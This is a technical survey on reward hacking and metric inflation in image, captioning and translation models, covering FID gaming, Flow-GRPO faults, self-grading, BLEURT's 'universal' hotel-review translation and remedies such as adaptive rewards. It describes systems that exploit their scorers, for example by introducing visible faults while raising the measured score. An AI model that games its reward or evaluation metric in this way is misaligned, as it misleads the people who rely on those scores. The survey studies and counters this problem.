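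They chose the best encoder for each dataset using the test results they report, so the scores for MedDINOv3 are probably slightly too high. This doesn't undermine the general finding, because using BiomedCLIP also gave better results than the generator without FD-loss on both datasets. The gains were smaller on brain scans, where the best encoder, BiomedCLIP, raised the Dice score from 65.0% to 66.9% for one tumour region and from 46.4% to 47.4% for another. Ordinary augmentation of the real scans, such as rotating and flipping them, did slightly better for both regions.

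### One-step generators compared with 50-step originals

Yang and colleagues also used FD-loss to turn a slow generator into a fast one. JiT normally builds an image over 50 steps, which take 200 passes through the network. They ran it for a single step, where it produces almost nothing recognisable, and trained it with FD-loss to make that one step sufficient. The results for JiT-L, the middle of three sizes, were:

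| Version of JiT-L | Passes per image | FID | Six-encoder average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps | 200 | 2.59 | 10.73 |
| Original, one step | 1 | 291.59 | 214.75 |
| Trained on Inception, one step | 1 | 0.77 | 12.86 |
| Trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, one step | 1 | 0.85 | 3.29 |

Compared with the 50-step original, training on Inception improves FID from 2.59 to 0.77 but worsens the average from 10.73 to 12.86. This comparison combines two changes, so it doesn't show that the training only gamed FID. Cutting 50 steps to one ruined the images, and FD-loss then restored most of their quality. Compared with the original's one-step images, training on Inception lowers the average by 94%.

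The table therefore can't isolate how much damage, if any, the training did, but it does show that FID is a poor guide to choosing between the slow original and its fast replacement. The version trained on Inception is much better than the original by FID, better by a smaller margin by ConvNeXt and CLIP, and worse by DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP. The version trained on three encoders beats the 50-step original on all six measures, and participants in the preference study also preferred JiT images after this kind of training.

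### When only the training score keeps improving

Freezing the generator gives a cleaner measure of inflation. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) froze pMF-B and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern they found cut FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it left visible high-frequency artefacts. The noise was the only change and it made the images worse, so the whole fall of 0.75 was inflation.

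They saw a milder version of this in ordinary training, when they trained JiT-B, the smallest JiT model, with FD-loss on Inception alone. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, Inception's FDr fell by 29.4% while CLIP's rose by 8.5%. The pattern resembles the over-optimisation curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for language models, with CLIP in place of their gold model. But CLIP also makes errors, so a rise of 8.5% in one run doesn't prove that people would have noticed a decline.

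Continued training can also fail without any gaming. Gao, Zhou and colleagues trained JiT-B for extra steps using SigLIP, Inception and MAE, and FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71. The average over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP rose only from 8.45 to 8.63. Gaming would have improved the scores from the training encoders, but those scores deteriorated most, which suggests that the optimisation had become unstable.

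### An encoder that changes with the generator

Gao, Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to the encoders being frozen. If a frozen encoder misses a fault, nothing in the loss corrects it. Their method, AdvFD, keeps the three frozen encoders and adds a fourth, which starts as a copy of Inception and changes during training.

The method alternates between two kinds of update. The first keeps the encoders fixed and changes the generator to lower the Fréchet distance they measure. The second keeps the generator fixed and changes the added encoder to increase the distance between real and generated images. The added encoder can therefore pick up differences that the frozen ones miss, and the next generator update targets them. This is similar to training a GAN, except that the second network learns features for comparing whole sets of images, whereas a GAN's discriminator scores images one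 by one.

The added encoder could increase the Fréchet distance without detecting any new difference. Multiplying all its features by 10, for example, would multiply the distance by 100. Gao, Zhou and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features, that is, shifting and rescaling them so that those of real images have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. With only one feature, whitening divides by that feature's standard deviation across real images, which would also be 10 times larger, so the scaling cancels out. Without whitening, JiT-B's FID was 10.69 instead of 0.79.

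The next table compares AdvFD with FD-loss. Both used SigLIP, Inception and MAE as frozen encoders, and the last two columns give the average FDr on ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP:

| Generator | FID: FD-loss | FID: AdvFD | Other encoders: FD-loss | Other encoders: AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
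| pMF-B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

AdvFD lowers the scores from the other encoders by 29% to 41% on the JiT models, but by at most 7% on the pMF models and not at all on pMF-B. FID would have been misleading about where the method helps, because JiT-L's FID improves by only 5% while its average over the other encoders improves by 41%.

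ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP are not fully held out, because Gao, Zhou and colleagues used their scores, among others, to compare settings on JiT-B, including the added encoder's weight and the network it starts from. This probably explains little of the gain on JiT-B, because all four weights they tried gave between 6.03 and 7.34 on the three encoders, below FD-loss's 8.45. The larger JiT models use the same weight and also improve. A more serious gap is that nobody rated the images in a controlled study, so the evidence that AdvFD's images look better comes from other automatic scores and selected examples.

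In this experiment, the added encoder helped only when it could adapt. Adding a frozen extra copy of Inception raised JiT-B's average over the six encoders from 5.53 to 11.02, whereas adding an adaptive copy lowered it to 3.92. A different remedy, a loss called DMD that adds another learned critic, lowered the average over the three encoders outside training to 6.75, not far behind AdvFD's result. But it raised FID to 1.77, so it failed by that metric.

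### Which differences make up FID

The scores so far show that encoders disagree, but not what the disagreements are about. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into parts that can be examined separately. FID equals the average squared shift needed to turn the Gaussian of the real features into that of the generated ones by the shortest route. If $x$ is a real feature vector, $T(x)$ the generated vector matched to it and $w$ a direction of length 1, that direction contributes

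$$\text{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\big(w\cdot(x-T(x))\big)^2\right]$$

The contributions of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to FID. If there were two features and every image shifted by (3, 1), FID would be 9 + 1 = 10, and the first feature's direction would account for 90% of it.

Lee and Kim applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with photographs from COCO as the real set. FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. To interpret this direction, they used CLIP to sort photographs by 24 concepts and looked for the combination that best matched it. The closest concept was simplicity of composition. The generated images showed single, clean subjects more often than COCO's photographs, which tend to be cluttered.

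This helps explain why FID became worse when they increased the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, even though the images scored better on ImageReward, which predicts human preferences. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from the same direction. The images' compositions had become even simpler, and this outweighed small improvements elsewhere.

Counting this difference in FID may be reasonable, since a generator that draws mostly single objects fails to reproduce the variety of COCO. But the difference doesn't measure whether each picture looks real or fits its caption. A generator trained on FID might remove the difference by drawing busier scenes, which could lower its FID by about 3.5 points. This would resemble Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' selection of images by class, except that the generator itself would change. Lee and Kim did not train a generator on FID, so it is unknown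 how much of a fall in FID would come from this direction.

The effect remained when DINOv2 replaced Inception. The largest direction in DINOv2's features also corresponded mainly to simple compositions, though less closely than Inception's, and accounted for 14% of the Fréchet distance. The same change in composition can therefore improve a Fréchet distance even if its encoder was not used in training, so agreement between two Fréchet distances is weaker evidence of better individual images than it seems.

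## Reward models as the training target in text-to-image reinforcement learning

FD-loss needs a scorer that a gradient can pass through, but reinforcement learning needs only the score, so it can train a generator on almost any automatic metric, even one that combines an object detector with hand-written rules. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) applied reinforcement learning to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which turns noise into an image over many steps, as a diffusion model does. The paper used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from language-model training.

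### One training step

GRPO compares several images for the same prompt, so the generator has to produce varied ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise to the image. Liu and colleagues added fresh noise along the way, in a form that in theory leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. A training step then runs as follows:

1. Generate 24 images for one prompt, using 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40 to save time.
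2. Score each finished image to get its reward $r_i$.
3. Compare each reward with the rest of the group by computing its advantage, $A_i=(r_i-\text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$.
4. Adjust the weights so that the denoising steps behind images with a positive advantage become more probable, and those behind images with a negative advantage less so. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to change any step's probability by more than a set proportion.
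5. Apply a penalty for distance from the starting model. This is the KL divergence times a coefficient $\beta$, and here it grows with the squared difference between the two models' denoising predictions.

Suppose a group has four images, with rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.177, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.951, 0.950, 0.950 and 0.949 give the same advantages. Late in training, when all the images in a group score well, the small differences that remain may be mostly scorer error, yet they affect the generator's updates as strongly as the large differences did earlier.

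### A benchmark's own scorer as the reward

The GenEval benchmark tests whether images show the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. It runs an object detector and applies rules to its output. Liu and colleagues used this pipeline as the training reward. For counting, the reward is one minus the relative error, so an image with three giraffes instead of four gets 0.75. They generated the training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed the test prompts. The final test therefore used new prompts but the same scorer as training. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95%.

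They also used a text-recognition check as both the training reward and the test metric. It counts the single-letter corrections needed to turn the recognised text into the requested text, divides that count by the length of the requested text, and subtracts the result from one. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" scores 0.75. Training raised the score from 0.59 to 0.92.

To look for damage, Liu and colleagues computed five other scores on a separate set of prompts. They used the aesthetic predictor, DeQA, which rates distortions and damaged textures, and three predictors of human preferences (ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward):

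| Training | Score trained on | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |

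Without the distance penalty, training with either reward lowered all five scores. With the penalty, the three preference scores ended higher than the original generator's, and the other two ended slightly lower. Both versions scored 95% on GenEval, so a reader could not have identified the damaged generator from that score alone.

Much of the improvement in following prompts looks real. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark whose objects and relationships differ substantially from those in the training prompts, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the score for object counts rose from 0.593 to 0.675. The texture score fell from 0.734 to 0.724. Liu and colleagues also trained a version on prompts for two to four objects and tested it on prompts for five or six, where accuracy rose from 13% to 48%. The counting skill evidently extends to larger numbers, but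 GenEval's detector also graded this test, and the effects of any errors it makes may extend to larger numbers too.

Training on PickScore, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pairs of images, caused a different problem. The other four scores rose even without the penalty, but the generator converged on a single style and drew nearly the same image from different starting noise. These scorers grade one image at a time, so they don't measure variety. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the quality scores stayed high because they overlap with PickScore. The aesthetic score, for instance, also uses CLIP features. The penalty preserved variety and lowered PickScore on the test prompts from 23.41 to 23.31.

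### Faults that the rewards overlook

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator, Janus-Pro, on different rewards. They used the preference predictor HPS; Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the objects in the prompt; ORM, a vision-language model that its developers fine-tuned to judge whether an image fits its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. During training, they tracked the HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM scores, along with the aesthetic score, PickScore, DeQA, UnifiedReward and VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

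Training mostly raised the scores most closely related to the reward. When the reward was Grounding DINO or ORM, it rose while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. Training on HPS raised both HPS and the aesthetic score, but the scores for matching the prompt fell, and the metrics collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not improve consistently under any reward. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier but smaller gains.

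The images changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training on HPS led to oversaturated colours, and training on the other two rewards led to simple scenes centred on the objects. All the settings, including the combination, also produced structural faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then used 202 pairs of images to test whether the scorers detect such faults. Each pair had one clean and one faulty image for the same prompt. The clean image received the higher HPS score in 108 pairs, just over half, and the higher aesthetic score in only 84. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Under GRPO, scoring the faulty image higher directly encourages the fault. A tie neither encourages nor discourages it, so the fault can still spread as a side effect of other changes.

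Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is an extra reward equal to the probability that a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. They used about 200 example images to improve the question's wording automatically. ArtifactReward gave the clean image a higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs, though this result is too favourable if the pairs overlap with the examples.

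The next table shows the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on the benchmark WISE, where GPT-4o grades how well an image fits the prompt, how realistic it is and how attractive. T2I-R1 is an existing method that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a question-answering model. In each pair of numbers, the second is the score after adding ArtifactReward:

| Training reward | Fit with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
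|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.63 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.60 |

Training on HPS alone is the clearest case of gaming here, because GPT-4o graded the images as more attractive but less realistic than before training. ORM and both combinations improved all three grades without any remedy. On the smaller Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters, every reward improved all three. Training on a reward can therefore introduce visible faults and still improve the images overall, at least by GPT-4o's grades.

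ArtifactReward raised realism in every setting but usually lowered aesthetics somewhat, a drop Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours. For the smaller model, they also report gains on a second benchmark, scored by two fine-tuned models. GPT-4o was not used in the training, but it is a vision-language model like the one behind ArtifactReward, so the two may miss some of the same faults.

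### Models that grade their own images

A unified multimodal model can both generate and interpret images, so its understanding component can supply the reward for its generating component. The two components typically share a backbone and pretraining data, which makes this one of the closest forms of sharing between a generator and its reward model.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, tried it with the unified model BAGEL. For a prompt $x$ of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) and a generated image $y$, the reward is the average log-probability that the understanding half assigns to each token:

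$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t},\,y)$$

Suppose the prompt asks for two cats and three of its tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for an average log-probability of −0.34. If the image shows five cats and the probability of "two" drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the average falls to −0.88. Some words are easy to guess without seeing the image, but this raises the score of every image in a group equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

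Huang and colleagues ran their own evaluation on five benchmarks that weren't used in training. On GenEval, self-grading added 5.5 points, while grading by Qwen3-VL-30B, the best external model they tried, added 4.3. Self-grading also led by 2.1 points on GenEval2 and 2 points on WISE. Larger external graders weren't consistently better. They suggest that BAGEL's understanding half is well suited to grading the images BAGEL produces.

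Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, used nearly the same reward, but took the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the average of their logarithms. They trained the model X-Omni on 50,000 text prompts and no external images. In their own tests, its score on GenEval, which is computed with detectors, rose from 0.68 to 0.81, and its score on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long prompts, rose from 84.08 to 85.68. On GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval that GPT-4.1 grades, they report a relative improvement of 43.3%.

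Inflated self-scoring is unlikely to explain these gains, because other networks produced the final scores. The gains are weaker evidence of how the images look. The reward depends on whether the prompt can be recovered from the image, so a picture with the prompt written across it would presumably score well. An object detector would reject that picture, but it could easily accept a recognisable cat with five legs. WISE does assess appearance, with realism and aesthetics making up 30% of its overall score.

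Self-grading can take other forms. In *SRUM* (2025), the unified model grades separate regions of its images, using an external segmentation model only to help locate them. *UniRL* (2025) has the model answer questions about its own images and backpropagates from the answers through the image, which gives the generator direct access to the understanding half's errors. By contrast, in *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), each half creates difficult inputs for the other, but two fixed scoring functions do the grading.

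### A reward trained against the generator

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used human judges to compare images from the original Stable Diffusion 3 with images from versions trained with PickScore or text recognition as the reward. The judges found the images from both trained versions lower in quality than the original's, and those from the text-recognition version also less attractive.

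Their remedy was to keep correcting the reward. They generated eight reference images per prompt with Qwen-Image, a stronger generator than the one being trained, and compared the average PickScore of these references with that of the trained generator's images. Whenever the trained generator's images scored higher, they took it as a sign of gaming and fine-tuned the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to tell the two sets apart. AdvFD's adaptive encoder uses the same idea.

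This doesn't work for text recognition, because its rules have no weights to train. For that task, Mao and colleagues added a second reward, the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference.

The new method's images differed greatly from Flow-GRPO's, although the two methods scored almost the same on the metrics they trained for. PickScore was 22.78 for the new method and 22.82 for Flow-GRPO, and text accuracy was 0.91 for both. Twelve expert raters compared the images on 100 prompts per setting. They preferred the new method's image quality in 70% of comparisons with the PickScore reward, and its aesthetics in 85.3% with the text reward.

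The correction was incomplete, since training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality somewhat relative to the original Stable Diffusion 3. Mao and colleagues therefore also tried replacing PickScore with a small classifier on top of a frozen DINOv2 encoder, again trained to separate reference images from generated ones. Raters preferred the resulting model to the original on aesthetics 72.4% of the time, and it also did better on quality and on matching the prompt. Three scores not used in training also improved: PickScore from 21.70 to 21.90, text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69. Training directly on each score would have produced larger gains, but here the generator had no opportunity to exploit the scorers.

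Reference images also determine which style the generator learns. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime. References from Qwen-Image presumably teach it Qwen-Image's style, whether or not people prefer that style.

### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues give two explanations for gaming. One is weak reward models, which predict human preferences poorly. The other is a loss with a single target for every prompt:

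$$\mathcal{L}(x)=C-\sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

Here $R_k$ are the rewards, $w_k$ their weights and $C$ a constant standing for the highest possible total. When Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, the range of scores differed considerably between prompts. They argue that if the best natural image for a prompt scores 0.7 and the target is 0.9, the generator can get past 0.7 only by exploiting the scorer.

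This loss does harm because it keeps pushing for a higher score after an image has reached the highest score its prompt allows. $C$ can't be the cause, because a constant has no gradient and training proceeds identically whatever its value. Their argument still supports giving each prompt its own stopping point.

To find a target, the researchers generate 50 images per prompt before training, score them with several reward models and keep the Pareto frontier. An image is on the frontier if no other image is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Training then moves the scores of new images towards the frontier using optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of points at the lowest total distance. Every 100 steps, the vision-language model GPT-4o checks the images and removes damaging reward models. After each removal, training resumes from an earlier checkpoint. Once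 only reliable reward models remain, better images found during training become the new targets.

Unlike GRPO, the method passes gradients through the reward models. It adds about 12% to the training time for the initial images and 3% to each step, while the GPT-4o checks account for 0.4% of the cost. Ba and colleagues report that it converges five times as fast.

Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the method to the original Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo 76% of the time. They preferred it to a generator trained only on HP, one of the two accurate reward models, 61% of the time. Three scores not used in training rose slightly: the aesthetic score by 1.3%, PickScore by 0.3% and ImageReward by 2.7%. Ba and colleagues also emphasise that 48% of the images beat the original on both ICT and HP, compared with 36% after training on HP alone, but both scorers were used as rewards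 in training.

### What the remedies cost

Mao and colleagues compared several remedies on Stable Diffusion 3. The scores are the ones that training aimed at, so they show how much of the intended gain each remedy gives up:

| Training | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with distance penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| PickScore and text rewards combined | 21.60 | 0.91 |
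| Mao and colleagues' method | 22.78 | 0.91 |

The distance penalty removed most of the gain in PickScore here, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments it barely reduced it. Training time may explain part of the difference, since Liu and colleagues found that the penalty slows training considerably, and Mao and colleagues trained for only 1,000 iterations. The penalty's strength also matters, because a large coefficient blocks improvement and a small one doesn't prevent gaming. *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) leaves the penalty out of one training stage to make optimisation more efficient and help the model generalise.

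Early stopping needs no extra computation but gives up any real improvement that further training would bring. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a distance penalty no better than early stopping for language models. Liu and colleagues disagree for images, because their generators trained with the penalty eventually reached about the same reward as those trained without it and kept their quality. The type of reward may explain the difference. GenEval accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a slower generator can catch up, while a reward model's score can keep rising as the generator exploits the model's errors.

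At its best checkpoint, the generator that Ba and colleagues trained on HPS alone had a 1.1% higher aesthetic score than the original model, a 2.6% higher ImageReward and a 0.2% lower PickScore. Their own method had similar scores, but annotators preferred it 74% of the time. Either the scores did not reflect differences that people saw, or early stopping had preserved the scores better than the quality of the images.

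Training on several rewards requires a weight for each, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Testing five values for each of four rewards means 625 combinations. Poorly chosen weights can also improve one reward while lowering another. Mao and colleagues' combination matched the best text accuracy but left PickScore below its starting value. In Ba and colleagues' study, annotators preferred images from the new method to images from a model trained on a weighted sum of four rewards 80% of the time, slightly more often than they preferred them to images from the original model. This suggests, indirectly, that training on the weighted sum had done little to improve the images.

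Among the remedies tested with GRPO, updating the reward has the strongest support from human raters, and it kept nearly all of the intended gain. It requires reference images and training a second network. As few as 200 references were enough in a test with the DINOv2 reward, although Mao and colleagues measured success there by similarity to the references in DINO's own features.

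## Captioning, translation and speech systems trained or selected by their own metric

Captioning, translation and speech systems can also be trained or selected using the same metrics that are later used to evaluate them. Some of the resulting errors are easier to check than flaws in a picture. For example, a wrong year in a translation is an error regardless of the translation's score.

### A captioner trained on CLIPScore

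*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) used CLIPScore as a training reward for a captioning model, aiming for more specific captions than training on CIDEr produces. CIDEr measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with human-written ones, which tend to mention only the most obvious objects.

The starting point was a model trained on human captions. For each image, the model wrote one caption by always taking the most probable next word and another by beam search, which extends several partial captions at once. Training then made the beam-search caption more probable if its CLIPScore was higher than the other caption's, and less probable if it was lower.

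The captions became more detailed but ungrammatical. One, for an image of a dog beside a plate of food, ended in "plate position position position". CLIP was trained to match captions with images, which does little to make it penalise such endings.

Cho and colleagues therefore added a grammar reward. They damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, then trained CLIP's text encoder and a small added network to tell the damaged captions from the originals. The new reward was CLIPScore plus twice the predicted probability that the caption was grammatical.

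In the table, retrieval is how often a CLIP model ranks the right photograph first for a caption. The last column shows how many of the words that people used to describe an image's background also appear in the caption:

| Final training | CLIPScore | Retrieval | CIDEr | Background words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 0.758 | 21.8% | 110.3 | 11.6% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 20.9% | 124.9 | 13.1% |
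| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 42.5% | 11.2 | 20.8% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 35.8% | 71.0 | 21.8% |

Captions produced by training on CLIPScore beat human-written captions on retrieval (the human captions reach only 29.5%), much as generated images beat photographs on R-precision. The measure based on background words doesn't depend on CLIP, and it suggests that the extra detail is real. But it ignores word order, so it can't detect broken sentences, and its code would count "carpet" as a match for "car".

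Cho and colleagues attribute the low CIDEr partly to details that the human captions leave out. That can't be the main reason, because the grammar reward raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0 without any loss of background words.

They also collected 500 votes on overall preference across 50 images. People preferred the captions trained on CLIPScore and grammar to those trained on CIDEr by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest tied. The lead over the model trained only on human captions was 49.0% to 41.8%, too narrow to be conclusive with so few images. Nobody rated the captions trained on CLIPScore alone, so it is unknown how heavily people would have penalised their bad grammar.

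### Choosing the translation most like the others

Translation systems can use a metric without any further training. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, generates many candidate translations and keeps the one that a metric rates as closest, on average, to the others:

$$y^\star=\arg\max_{h\in C}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}u(x,h,s)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $C$ the set of candidates, $S$ the set of translations they are compared with, and $u$ the metric. $C$ and $S$ are often the same set. Suppose the metric scores three candidates in pairs, giving 0.9 for the first and second, 0.6 for the first and third, and 0.5 for the second and third. The candidates' average scores against the other two are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.55, so the first is selected.

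Minimum Bayes risk decoding filters out mistakes that few candidates share, if the metric penalises them. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used it to look for blind spots in COMET, a neural network that predicts a human rating from a source sentence, a translation and a reference translation. They drew 100 candidates per sentence for translation between English and German.

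Amrhein and Sennrich checked number errors by hand in translations selected with different metrics. They found genuine errors in 7.2% of numbers with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version, compared with 4.4% for BLEU and 4.6% for chrF++, which count shared words and character sequences. In one case, the source said that a musician left his band in 1970, but the translation selected with COMET said 1980. Most of the candidates in such cases had the right number.

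They then altered correct translations and measured how much COMET's average score fell. Changing a number lowered it by 0.037 points, changing a person's name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. The pattern remained when they used human references instead of sampled candidates, so COMET can also be insensitive to these errors when scoring ordinary translations.

Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET after adding about 61,000 examples with altered numbers and names, which they gave lower ratings. Selecting translations with the retrained COMET led to fewer errors, but it still did worse than selecting with BLEU and chrF++ in six of eight comparisons. The researchers suspect that the pretrained language model inside COMET gives similar vectors to different numbers and to different rare names.

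MBR can still improve translations overall. Amrhein and Sennrich cite a human evaluation in which people preferred translations selected with BLEURT, another neural metric, to those from beam search.

### Training on BLEURT

Unlike selection, training can make a bad output common. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on six metrics using minimum risk training. The model generates 12 translations of each source sentence, and the metric scores them against the reference. Training then makes the higher-scoring translations more probable, without passing gradients through the metric.

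Training an English-to-German translation model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% and reduced its BLEU score to zero. The model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same German hotel review, and another 386 as a version that differed only in one capital letter. The review praises the hotel's location and helpful staff. BLEURT scored it 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

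Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the translation model's training data, so the model could easily produce such sentences. They suggest that BLEURT overrates these sentences because its own training data came from similar sources. BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities as its score, had a comparable fault. Training a German-to-English model on it led to translations that consisted of "Mallorca!" repeated.

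These failures did not always occur. When the models translated into English, training on BLEURT also raised COMET and UniTE, a related metric. Training on COMET from English to German raised COMET by 13% and UniTE by about 10%, while BLEU fell by 15%. BLEU may have fallen only because the model chose different words from the reference. However, the rise in UniTE is weak evidence of better quality because UniTE and COMET use the same pretrained language model, XLM-RoBERTa. Yan and colleagues found that metrics with a common pretrained model tend to agree more closely.

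To remedy this, they combined metrics or kept part of the ordinary training loss, which compares the output with the reference word by word. Both methods tie the model to the reference's actual words, and they improved the translations as well as the metrics' robustness.

### When a related metric does the grading

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, is used both to develop a system and to evaluate it. They studied a mild case, in which the metric is used only to select training data, and a stronger one, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, in which it is used to select the system's output from a set of candidates.

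In one mild case, researchers trained a small language model to translate, using 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or because a metric rated them highest. From English to Chinese, choosing with CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, improved the scores on all nine metrics tested, including BLEU, which rose from 21.70 to 26.16. Each of the three metrics used as filters gave its best score to the system trained on its own selection, so the scores show that filtering helps but not which filter is best.

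MBR produced more disagreement. The table shows English-to-Chinese results for a 7-billion-parameter translation model that generated 20 candidates per sentence. MetricX estimates errors, so lower is better:

| Selection | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| By COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| By BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

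Selecting translations by COMET or BLEURT improved MetricX scores, but selecting by COMET slightly lowered BLEURT scores, and vice versa. In the other three language directions, selecting by either metric raised both COMET and BLEURT scores. This may be because the translations were better or because the two metrics share errors.

To separate these possibilities, Pombal and colleagues replaced the model with a version ten times larger, without using any metric for selection. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of translations. With COMET selection, this fell to about 63%, and translations with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET, though less strongly, and COMET's scores also became too high relative to human ratings.

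The effect appeared in the 2024 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where one system selected its translations with COMET. The organisers ranked the systems automatically with MetricX and a larger version of CometKiwi instead. This system still came first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not confirm that result.

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated COMET scores with MintAdjust, which learns to predict COMET from several other metrics, using translations that no metric selected. It then applies the prediction to the affected system. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with human comparisons between systems, the correction raised COMET's result only from 0.8277 to 0.8278 across all systems, and from 0.6775 to 0.6846 among the strongest ones. MetricX scored 0.8219 and 0.6522, so switching to it was no better than keeping the inflated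 COMET scores. A different mix of input metrics and training systems reached 0.8656 across all systems, but that was the best of many variants tried on the same test data.

Another approach is to change how outputs are selected. According to Pombal and colleagues, Kovacs and colleagues (2024) found that metrics used for MBR are biased towards outputs selected with them or with correlated metrics. Selecting with several metrics together brought the results closer to human judgement. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects with one version of CometKiwi, grades with five other metrics and adds human ratings for English to Japanese. The human ratings are particularly useful because one of the five metrics, XCOMET, is from the same family as CometKiwi.

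WMT now treats automatic rankings as provisional. For its 2025 competition, WMT (2025) announced a panel of language models as judges to reduce metric bias. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic scores might still favour systems that use MBR or rerank their candidates with a metric. An official ranking based on human evaluation then replaced the preliminary one. WMT (2026) also specifies human evaluation in its task description. Teams can still tune their systems on a metric, but any resulting inflation in automatic scores won't decide the official ranking.

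### Speech that scores well and sounds worse than noise

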